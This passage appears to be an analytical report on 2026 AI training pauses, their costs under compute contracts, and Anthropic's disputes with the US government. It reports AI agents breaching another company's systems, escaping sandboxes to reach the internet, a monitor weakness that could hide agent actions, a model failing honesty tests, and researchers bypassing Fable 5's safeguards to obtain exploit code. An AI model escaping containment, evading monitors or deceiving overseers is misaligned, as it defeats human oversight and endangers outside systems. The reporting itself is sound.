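| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April: Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview | General release | Other Claude models, and Mythos Preview at selected organisations | Customers outside the selected group | At the launch |
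| August: OpenAI pauses training for two weeks | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Smaller training runs, tests and paid services | OpenAI's researchers, and customers waiting for new models | August 18 |
| August: OpenAI delays its largest planned run | That run, until August 28 | The same | Investors and customers expecting a stronger model | August 18 |
| August: Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments | Those environments for several weeks, and outside cyber evaluations | Paid services | Anthropic's researchers and outside evaluators | August 31 |
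| September 3: OpenAI starts releasing GPT-6 Astra with cyber limits | Advanced hacking help for most users | The rest of the model | Security firms without special access | September 1 |
| September 20: OpenAI pauses training again | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models, until October 1 | Paid services | OpenAI's researchers, and investors | About September 25 |
| September: OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The release planned for October | GPT-6 Astra and older models | Customers who had planned around the new model | September 28, from a press report |
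| November: Anthropic delays its next model | Early training, until January | Paid services | Investors and suppliers | November 30 |

### What the labs stopped

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards its better attempts. In July, OpenAI's agents had got into another company's systems during a test, and the coming GPT-6 Astra was showing signs of very strong hacking ability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses, and expand its monitoring. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while researchers used smaller runs to check how the models behaved. It let the large run go ahead on August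 28, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

The disruption inside OpenAI was greater than "two weeks" suggests. The company had also stopped its researchers from running frontier models wherever the models could execute code or reach the internet. It checked each job before allowing it to resume, and a significant number were still waiting for safer environments when it announced the pause. Help Net Security reports "significant costs and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure. The new monitoring also adds a permanent burden, which OpenAI estimates at 20% more computing to run the models it covers.

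The September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's admission that these flaws let agents "escape sandboxes, move between systems, and reach the live internet". OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training 11 days after the pause began.

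OpenAI's published list of its own security weaknesses is fairly good evidence that it paused for safety, because a lab that wanted an excuse for a late model would be unlikely to publish one. The list is weaker evidence that OpenAI had fixed enough to resume. Two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported on October 22 that an earlier review had found several more weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

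Anthropic described its August measures in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had paused only the riskier training environments, so other training could continue.

The pauses ended within weeks, but some restrictions have lasted. On November 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same underlying model. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic offers Mythos only to organisations it has vetted for cybersecurity or biomedical research. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, whose public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

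Selling a model in two versions costs a lab much less than withholding it, since most customers never wanted the dangerous capabilities. This works only if safeguards separate the two versions. It also helps little with a model such as GPT-6.1 Astra, which failed honesty tests, because nobody wants a dishonest model. In late October, Thezvi was waiting for a version 6.2, which suggests that OpenAI had moved on from 6.1 instead of fixing it for release.

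### Who heard, and when

The public learned of OpenAI's two-week August pause on the 18th, from *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). The pause seems to have been over, or nearly over, by then. In September, news of an 11-day pause came out about five days after it began.

OpenAI was slower to announce that it had started again. It resumed training on October 1 and said so on October 23. For three weeks, anyone relying on its public statements would have thought that training of its best models was still paused. A hospital software firm had no reason to care, but an investor valuing OpenAI's shares, or a supplier guessing when the next order would come, would have been working from outdated information for twice as long as the pause had lasted.

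OpenAI may have told its largest partners more. Help Net Security, The Straits Times and The Tribune mention no private notice of either pause to investors, suppliers or customers, but OpenAI could have given notice under confidential contracts without reporters finding out. The public dates are therefore the latest dates on which partners could have learned of the pauses, and a complaint that OpenAI failed to inform a particular partner would need evidence from that partner.

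OpenAI did contact more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and it also warned the maintainers of software in which it had found flaws. These warnings were about danger to the recipients and did not include when training would stop or start. But they show that OpenAI can reach many outside organisations during a security crisis when it thinks they need to know.

Leaving customers to learn about GPT-6.1 Astra from a newspaper seems harder to justify. Reuters relayed *The Wall Street Journal*'s report that OpenAI had shelved the model on September 28, days before October, when it had planned to release it. Telling customers that a model will be late doesn't help attackers. The news could help a rival, and OpenAI may not have finished its tests much earlier. But once it had decided, a short message would have let customers cancel the engineering work they had scheduled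 for October.

When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview, it did more than notify some of its partners. Under Project Glasswing, it gave the model to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other selected organisations so that they could find and repair security flaws in widely used software. Anthropic had a good reason to include these three companies, since a flaw in their software can expose millions of people. But they also sell security products, so a smaller security firm left out of the group could fairly complain that Anthropic's safety measure had given its competitors an advantage. Anthropic could answer the complaint by publishing how it chose the members and letting others apply.

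Anthropic announced its latest delay on November 30, although the training had been due to start that month. By then it was a listed company, and buyers in its share offering had paid for their shares less than two weeks earlier. The announcement date does not show when Anthropic made the decision. If it decided before the sale, those buyers could ask why it had not told them, but they would struggle to show a loss because the shares rose on the news.

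### What Anthropic owes if it stops training

A lab that stops training still has to pay for most of its computers. Anthropic's prospectus is the best source on these costs because OpenAI has not published a prospectus.

| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to spend | If it uses less | When it can leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | It pays the difference | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
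| Google | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | It pays the difference | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion from November 2026 to May 2033 | It still owes the minimum | After a serious breach that Microsoft fails to fix, or for capacity never delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | It still owes the fees until it cancels | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |

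The Google minimum was $114.5 billion in the October filing. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) gives the higher figure from the version Anthropic filed on November 2.

These contracts differ in how they treat a short pause. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains that the Amazon agreement has a "true-up" provision, under which Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less than it promised. At an even pace of $11 billion a year, Anthropic would fall about $420 million behind if it used none of Amazon's computers for two weeks. It could catch up by using more later, as long as the contract measures the minimum over a long enough period. With a fixed monthly fee, as at SpaceXAI, the customer can't make up the unused weeks later.

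Amazon has also taken a risk on Anthropic. Mint reports that Amazon built Rainier, a campus of data centres, to train and run Anthropic's models. Without a guaranteed minimum, Amazon would probably have charged more or built less.

### Why the totals differ so much

Press estimates of Anthropic's computing commitments range from about $450 billion to more than $800 billion because the reporters were working from different drafts and counting different things.

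According to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026), Reuters found a total of at least $518 billion in a confidential draft, about 80% of it non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. Anthropic kept signing and enlarging contracts after that draft. The public filing of October 26 showed three increases totaling almost $53 billion: the Google minimum rose from $111.1 billion to $114.5 billion, the Microsoft minimum from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion, and the SpaceXAI ceiling from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion.

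*The Wall Street Journal*'s figure of about $450 billion, which thezvi quotes, covered cloud computing agreements. It seems to leave out about $161.2 billion in equipment rent that Anthropic owes the chip company Broadcom, which would bring the total to roughly $611 billion. On the day of the public filing, Forlini (2026) gave a different figure in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

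Tom's Hardware reached $782 billion to $807 billion by adding up every deal named in the October filing. The total includes $125 billion to $150 billion for Google-designed chips that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031, although it will owe the money only if suppliers deliver them and various conditions are met. It also counts the SpaceXAI agreements at their maximum value, which Anthropic would not reach if either side cancelled. MarketWatch's estimate of $807 billion also mixed firm commitments with possible spending, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

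Anthropic could have prevented much of the confusion. *Anthropic's S-1* (The National Law Review, 2026) points out that the table of contractual obligations was blank in the October filing. The company filled it in on November 2 with a total of $895.4 billion, which it raised to $900.9 billion eight days later. This total excludes the future Google-designed chips but is still higher than Tom's Hardware's sum, probably because it includes agreements that the October filing did not describe individually.

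Even the official figure is a poor guide to what Anthropic must pay. About $213.8 billion of it depends on conditions, such as a supplier raising the money to build, or falls under contracts that can be terminated. The figure also leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under arrangements that set no fixed amount. The official figure and these additional payments total more than $1 trillion, but Anthropic may never have to pay some of it.

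The timing of the payments matters more than the total when judging a pause. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Payments in that first year average about $2.7 billion every two weeks.

### The price of two idle weeks

The cost of idle capacity is simple to estimate for the SpaceXAI contracts because Anthropic pays by the month. The fee reaches about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That is about $37.2 billion a year, or $102 million a day. If all that capacity sat idle for two weeks, Anthropic would still pay about $1.4 billion for it.

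The computers would probably not all sit idle. Anthropic runs its computers as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", Tom's Hardware reports, so it can move some from training to serving customers. The table shows the cost if a quarter, half or all of the SpaceXAI capacity went unused. It also shows the cost at $1.25 billion a month, the fee in the original May contracts, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026).

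| Share left idle for two weeks | At the May fee | At the full fee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | $0.14 billion | $0.36 billion |
| 50% | $0.29 billion | $0.71 billion |
| 100% | $0.58 billion | $1.43 billion |

These amounts apply to a future pause at Anthropic. They do not measure what the summer pauses cost, because SpaceXAI was still adding capacity then and the two-week pause was at OpenAI, which has different contracts.

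Anthropic's past spending gives a rough check. In the first half of 2026 it spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware. Two weeks at that rate cost about $460 million. Anthropic paused only some of its training environments in August, so the computing it left idle was probably worth much less, even if it found no other use for the machines.

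Anthropic had plenty of other work for the machines. It told investors that customers consistently wanted more computing than it had. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of extra capacity at short notice in the third quarter. Capacity bought this way costs more than capacity under long contracts. Spread evenly over the quarter, the purchases come to about $760 million every two weeks. If a training pause had freed suitable machines, Anthropic could have used them in place of some of these purchases. Replacing all the purchases for two weeks would have recovered more than half of the $1.43 billion in the worst case.

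A company cannot always move the work. It may have already paid for the short-term capacity, or its training machines may be poorly suited to serving thousands of customers at once. A security problem can also make the machines unusable. After the July incident, OpenAI could not hand its research systems over to customers because it needed to repair them. The 25% row is therefore a reasonable guess for a pause over one dangerous model when demand is high, while a pause over the safety of a whole data centre would be closer to the bottom row.

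### Whether fixed payments discourage a pause

The $1.4 billion is a fixed payment that Anthropic would owe whether or not it paused, so strictly speaking it is not a cost of pausing. By pausing, the lab gives up whatever it would have earned or learned by using the computers.

The contracts still make pausing less attractive, because they stop a lab from saving money on computing it doesn't use. Suppose a two-week pause delays a new model and costs a lab $2 billion in profit. If the lab paid only for the computing it used, it would save about $1.4 billion and lose $0.6 billion overall. With a fixed fee, it loses the whole $2 billion. If it can move half the machines to other work worth what they cost, it loses about $1.3 billion. The fixed payments therefore matter less when a lab can easily move its computers to other work.

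Managers may also give the payments more weight than the arithmetic justifies. An idle data centre is much easier to see than the risk that a pause avoids, especially if the pause works, and someone has to explain the idle data centre to the board.

Some of Anthropic's financing could discourage a pause more directly. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes an agreement under which Google would provide up to $20 billion in further financing. That amount would fall by as much as $10 billion if Google bought shares alongside the public offering. Access depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months, and Google can defer the money if revenue misses its targets. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity.

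A two-week training pause would be unlikely to trigger either condition. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the revenue targets, and it can keep taking delivery of computers during the pause. But a long delay to a new model might push revenue below a target just when Anthropic needed the money. Google could then withhold funds as a result of a safety decision it had no right to veto.

### What the pauses meant for suppliers

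Veni Dhir of ADP Ventures told Observer that "the biggest guaranteed winners are the infrastructure layer". She is right during a short pause, because suppliers get paid even for machines that nobody is using. Their risk is that the pause becomes a cancellation, or leads other people to expect the lab to buy less in future.

SpaceX is the clearest example. An unnamed "Customer B" accounted for 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). From early 2027 Anthropic can end the contracts on 90 days' notice. If it did, SpaceX would receive about $9 billion at the full rate during the notice period and then lose the income. Unlike most suppliers, SpaceX could use the machines itself, because it trains its own Grok models.

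SpaceX can also cancel by giving Anthropic 90 days' notice, and might do so if it wanted the machines for Grok. A lab that values this right because it might need a long safety pause has to accept that its supplier can leave just as quickly. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the first agreement could end by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May, before much of the replacement capacity arrives.

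Smaller suppliers have to borrow before they can build, and lenders look at the lab's promise to pay. Lambda, for example, must lease a building by a deadline, or either side can cancel $34.9 billion of its $41.3 billion agreement with Anthropic. If news of a pause made lenders or landlords nervous, such a supplier could lose the contract even if Anthropic had paid every bill. A lab could do a lot to prevent this by promptly telling the supplier that the pause won't affect payments.

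The effects on OpenAI's suppliers are harder to judge. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years. The cloud company CoreWeave said that month that its contracts with OpenAI were worth up to $22.4 billion. An 11-day training pause is negligible compared with contracts that long. It would matter to Oracle or CoreWeave mainly if it was a sign that OpenAI would need less computing for years.

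Technology shares fell briefly after Amodei's September essay, but that fall can't show how much either pause cost Oracle or CoreWeave, if anything. The essay was about the whole industry and came out between OpenAI's two pauses.

### OpenAI's postponed listing

On September 13, between the two pauses, The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI would not list its shares that year because it was putting safety first as concern grew about the pace of AI development.

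OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. It had already filed confidentially for a listing, and Tom's Hardware notes that Altman ruled one out for the year amid widespread doubts about an AI bubble. OpenAI would also have had to describe the July incident in a prospectus while it was still repairing its systems. This report counts the decision as a safety decision because OpenAI presented it as one, and Altman may have been sincere. But it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would give up for safety, since waiting may have suited the company anyway.

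Existing investors and employees were affected most, because they had to wait longer to sell their shares on a public market. They did at least learn this from Altman's announcement months before the end of the year. Suppliers lost the reassurance of seeing OpenAI raise a large sum from the public.

Staying private might make it easier for OpenAI to pause, because it has no public share price to fall. Anthropic's shares rose after its November delay, which gives little support to this idea, but investors might react very differently if a delay made Anthropic lose its lead.

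### What a longer pause would cost

The pauses of 2026 were cheap partly because they were short. If Anthropic stopped all training for six months, it would owe its suppliers about $35 billion during the pause, based on next year's payments. If two-thirds of the capacity had been meant for training and research, as in the first half of 2026, and half of that could not be put to other use, about $12 billion would be wasted. Anthropic has enough cash to cover that.

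The greater danger is to Anthropic's income. The company expects to pay an average of about $117 billion a year for computing between October 2027 and the end of 2030. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was running at about $68 billion a year. It is counting on rapid growth, and Kahn warns that the fixed bills would severely squeeze its margins if demand slowed. Infobae reports that Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, already expects Anthropic to make a profit within a quarter or two and then return to losses.

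If customers moved to a rival with a better model during those six months, some would stay there. Losing 20% of revenue at the third-quarter pace would cost the lab nearly $14 billion in the first year, more than the idle machines, and the losses could continue for years. Its payments to suppliers would not fall with its revenue. Fixed payments are therefore a modest obstacle to a two-week pause but a serious one to a pause long enough for rivals to pull ahead. Keeping a promise to put safety first would also cost a lab the most during that longer pause.

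Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had to make that choice in 2026. OpenAI stopped training for about two weeks in August and 11 days in September, and Anthropic planned to begin its delayed model in January. They deserve credit for acting before the law required them to, and the September repairs suggest that even a short pause can be useful. But paying customers could carry on as before, so the pauses are little evidence of whether a lab would switch off a profitable model that thousands of businesses were using. Anthropic did take models away from customers that summer, because the US government had ordered it to restrict them.

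## Anthropic's disputes with the US government and their effect on partners

The June 2026 restrictions were Anthropic's second serious dispute with the US government that year. The first was over military use of its Claude models and ended with the government telling other companies to stop dealing with Anthropic. In both cases, much of the harm fell on partners who had no part in the decision.

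### The two uses Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts of what followed.

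Anthropic had already loosened its usual rules for the department, allowing it to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The department was not allowed to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. These two limits existed only in the contract. Once a model was running on the department's systems, Anthropic could not see what users asked, alter the model or switch it off.

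In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" before Claude could join a new platform, GenAI.mil. In January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, required a similar clause in all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

The government argued that a supplier should not limit what the military may lawfully do. Hegseth told Amodei in February that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. This position has a good democratic justification, because the department, unlike Anthropic, answers to Congress and the courts. It also has a practical one. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. If he is right, an officer might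 have had to phone the company during an operation.

Amodei replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

A lab that trained and tested a model is well placed to judge whether it is reliable. The surveillance argument is partly about what the law ought to allow, and Anthropic has no special authority on that. But a company doesn't need such authority to decline to sell something the customer can buy elsewhere, and Hegseth said he had many other vendors to choose from.

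### From an ultimatum to a ban

On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. He was thus treating Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

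The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He gave his own department up to six months to replace Claude, but the ban on contractors took effect at once.

On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, but the negotiations continued. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close here".

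### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, one in California and one in Washington, because challenges under the two laws had to go to different courts. The courts disagreed about the limits of the government's authority.

| Government measure | Who had to stop using Claude | Position in mid-November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trump's order of February 27 | Every federal agency | Judge Lin ruled it unlawful in August |
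| Hegseth's announcement of February 27 | Any company doing business with the military, even in unrelated work | Judge Lin ruled it unlawful in August |
| Designation under section 3252, a military procurement law | Suppliers to national security systems | Judge Lin set it aside in August |
| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | The Department of War, and contractors in their work for it | A Washington appeals court upheld it in September, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October |

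Judge Lin blocked the measures before her in March and issued a full ruling on them on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it publicly, and that it had barred the company without first giving it a hearing. She also found that Section 3252 did not apply, because it concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system.

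The government's written justification was a four-page memo by Michael. The memo relied heavily on the claim that Anthropic had a back door into models already in use, which the government later backed away from. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic, and Judge Lin thought this rested mainly on the company's public statements.

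The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the government on September 25. The law before it was broader than the one in the Californian case, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" and "no quarrel" with the Californian ruling.

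Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law let the government blacklist a contractor for enforcing its own restrictions honestly and openly. Her objection matters to other labs because they also train their models to refuse some requests. The majority was considering a company in an open dispute with the department, so the ruling may not apply to a lab that has accepted the department's terms. But a lab considering refusing them now has to take the risk of the same penalty into account.

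Neither ruling is necessarily final. The National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that Judge Lin made her injunction permanent and refused the government a short delay. The government had appealed her earlier injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The day after the August ruling, *US judge rules Trump administration’s blacklisting of Anthropic illegal* (Erkul Dayanc, 2026) reported that the government could appeal or wait for the other case. It is unclear whether the government has since appealed. Anthropic's request for the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

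### What contractors, cloud companies and investors faced

A company might sell planning software built on Claude to both airlines and the air force. Under Hegseth's announcement, it would have had to give up Claude completely or lose its military work. The surviving designation would require it to remove Claude only from its work for the department. It could keep Claude in the airline version, though it might have to pay for two versions of its software.

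Contractors had to act before they knew which rule applied. Trade associations told Judge Lin's court that the measures had led to "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". Some of their members had products that already included work produced with Claude, and had no clear guidance on whether they could still sell those products. Outside defence, one Anthropic partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

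Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military. Taken literally, Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" would have stopped them from reselling Claude and from supplying the computers that run it. Judge Lin found that nothing in section 3252 let him impose such a broad ban. The formal letter, which was much narrower, reached Anthropic only on March 4, so for five days the cloud companies' lawyers had little guidance beyond a social media post.

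Anthropic also heard from worried investors and from more than 100 business customers who were afraid to be associated with it. Anthropic estimated that the full ban could cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

By comparison, the department's own contract was small. At its maximum value it would bring in $100 million a year, about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. Most of the revenue at risk therefore came from other organisations. The government's threat was powerful because losing every company that wanted to keep the department as a customer could hurt Anthropic badly.

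Anthropic had a reason to estimate its losses as high as it could, because it was asking a court for urgent relief. The losses it feared do not show in its later revenue growth or in the demand for its shares in November. That doesn't prove the fear was exaggerated, since Judge Lin blocked most of the ban within a month.

The D.C. Circuit gave the wider effects less weight when it refused in April to suspend the designation. It compared the military's needs during an active conflict with a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse). That description leaves out the contractors who were rebuilding their products.

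### How rival labs responded

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Department of War within hours of the ban. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor at a bad time for Anthropic, which is a reason to give his view somewhat less weight. But the speed of the deal shows how little a lab may achieve by refusing alone. If a rival will supply the same service on the same terms, the refusal only changes who provides it.

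Anthropic's argument about reliability partly withstands this objection. Anthropic had tested Claude but not OpenAI's models, so it could reasonably refuse to let Claude control weapons regardless of what others did. The objection is harder to answer on surveillance, where a rival's model might do just as much harm.

Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting it in Washington. In California, 38 people working at major AI companies also took its side, warning that the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers. They could not speak for their employers, which might gain customers if Anthropic lost.

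### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected organisations on June 9, 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, it received a US government order to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced this to customers the same day. Customers got no advance warning because Anthropic had received none.

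Anthropic was complying with a government order that it thought was a mistake. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a fair legal process based on technical facts. The letter it received gave no details of the security concern. Because the withdrawal wasn't Anthropic's own safety decision, those 18 days aren't evidence that it would give up revenue for safety. They do show how a sudden withdrawal affects customers, whatever the reason for it.

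The government acted after learning that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, though it also says the Commerce Department's testing centre called its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

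Amazon's research therefore contributed to the loss of a model that Amazon itself was reselling. It is unclear from Anthropic's account whether Amazon told Anthropic about the problem before the government found out. A lab's partners can also owe it warnings. A cloud company that finds a flaw should normally tell the lab at once, even if it also has to tell the government, because the lab may be able to fix the flaw before anyone orders a shutdown.

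Customers could keep using Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, and the company apologised for the disruption. It did not offer a refund or credit in either of its announcements, and it does not promise one in its standard terms. MacRumors' *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Available Again After U.S. Lifts Export Controls* (2026) reports that most subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 for the first week after it returned, and then had to pay for it with usage credits. Anthropic did not describe this access as compensation.

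Anthropic restored access to the models in stages. On June 26 the government let it restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, and on June 30 the government lifted the controls. Direct customers could use Fable 5 again on July 1. Anthropic promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds "as quickly as possible", so customers who had bought through resellers had to wait longer. Some foreign organisations that had previously had access to Mythos 5 were also still waiting.

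Anthropic had also added a filter to Fable 5 before it returned. The filter blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it stopped harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Fable 5 passed those requests to Opus 4.8 and told the user. A software company that had tested Fable 5 in its first three days would have had to test it again.

Those three days also limited the damage, because few businesses could have come to depend on a model so quickly. The same order would have done far more damage if hospitals and banks had been using the model for a year.

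Anthropic has since tried to make another surprise less likely. It promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of bypasses. The scale would measure how much a bypass adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. If governments adopted the scale, customers could better judge whether a reported flaw might lead to a shutdown. But the scale, as Anthropic first described it, included no promise to notify customers.

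### What a backup has to cover

The two cases call for different backups. In June, a company could have switched from Fable 5 to an older Claude model, often with little new work. In February, a federal agency needed a model from another lab, because the order covered everything Anthropic made. The Department of Health and Human Services had already announced that it would disable Claude when it told its staff on March 2 to "identify potential alternatives."

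Buying Claude from a second cloud company would not have helped in either case, because all the clouds sold the same models and the orders applied to the models or to the company that made them.

Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises businesses to consider open models that they can own, or to avoid the newest models. An open model keeps running whatever happens to the lab, but it may be less capable, and the business has to maintain it. Waiting a few months before adopting a new model has smaller drawbacks and would have avoided the problem in this case. It would not have helped federal agencies, which had used Claude for about two years.

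Foreign customers have the most reason to worry about losing access. India is Anthropic's second-largest market, and the Indian company TCS had recently agreed to give Claude to 50,000 employees, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Restores Access To Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). If Anthropic could have checked users' nationality in June, its American customers might have kept Fable 5, but most TCS staff would still have lost it. A second American lab might not be a safe backup for foreign customers, since the government could issue the same kind of order to several labs at once.

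*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to clients, says AI developers and their customers should consider whether they need ways to establish users' nationality. Labs that do this could comply with a similar order without cutting off every user. But they would have to collect sensitive information from millions of people, and nationality checks would make such orders easier to issue because fewer Americans would notice them.

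### Whether to consult partners before taking a stand

Anthropic had no chance to consult anyone in June, but the military dispute lasted for months. Anthropic knew by autumn 2025 that the department wanted it to drop its restrictions, and it knew on February 24 exactly what Hegseth was threatening. Contractors who had built products on Claude would also be harmed if he carried out the threat, so they can reasonably argue that Anthropic should have talked to them first.

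Partners such as contractors might also have told Anthropic which military systems depended on Claude and how long it would take to replace. Anthropic could have used that information to ask for a longer transition or to prepare help for the companies that would need it most.

But contractors would have been poor judges of whether Anthropic should give in, because their income came from the department and most would probably have urged Anthropic to sign. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sold to the department as well, and they had competing models. If Anthropic had consulted these companies, the department would very likely have learned how nervous they were and used that in the negotiations.

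Partners had also had some warning of Anthropic's position. The two restrictions had been in its terms with the department from the beginning, and newspapers covered the dispute in January and February. The department was the one seeking to change the arrangement. Contractors therefore had less reason to object than if Anthropic had suddenly added a new restriction, since everybody had worked under the existing ones for two years.

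The government also bears most of the responsibility for the contractors' losses. It could have ended its own contract and bought from another lab, which is the risk a supplier normally takes when it refuses a customer's terms. Instead it tried to punish every company that worked with Anthropic, and Judge Lin found that unlawful. If labs needed their partners' agreement whenever a government threatened those partners, the government could win any dispute by threatening enough of them.

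Still, the threat was no longer hard to foresee after February 24. Anthropic owed its partners a prompt warning, even if it did not owe them a say in its decisions. It could have told companies with military contracts that a ban was possible, listed the products likely to be affected, and offered technical help with switching. None of this would have revealed its negotiating position, and Amodei published that position two days later. Anthropic may have warned some partners privately, but the confusion among more than 100 of its customers suggests that any warnings reached too few of them.

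Anthropic later defended its partners' interests. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a statement in which the company said it had sued to protect "our customers, and our partners" as well as itself. The lawsuits removed the broadest ban, which helped contractors that could not have afforded to challenge it themselves, though some had already switched to another model by then.

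## Contract and governance terms that could reconcile the two

Although no contract could have prevented the government's order of June 2026, a good one could have specified in advance which model would replace Fable 5, who would phone the customers that needed it most, and what those customers would stop paying for.

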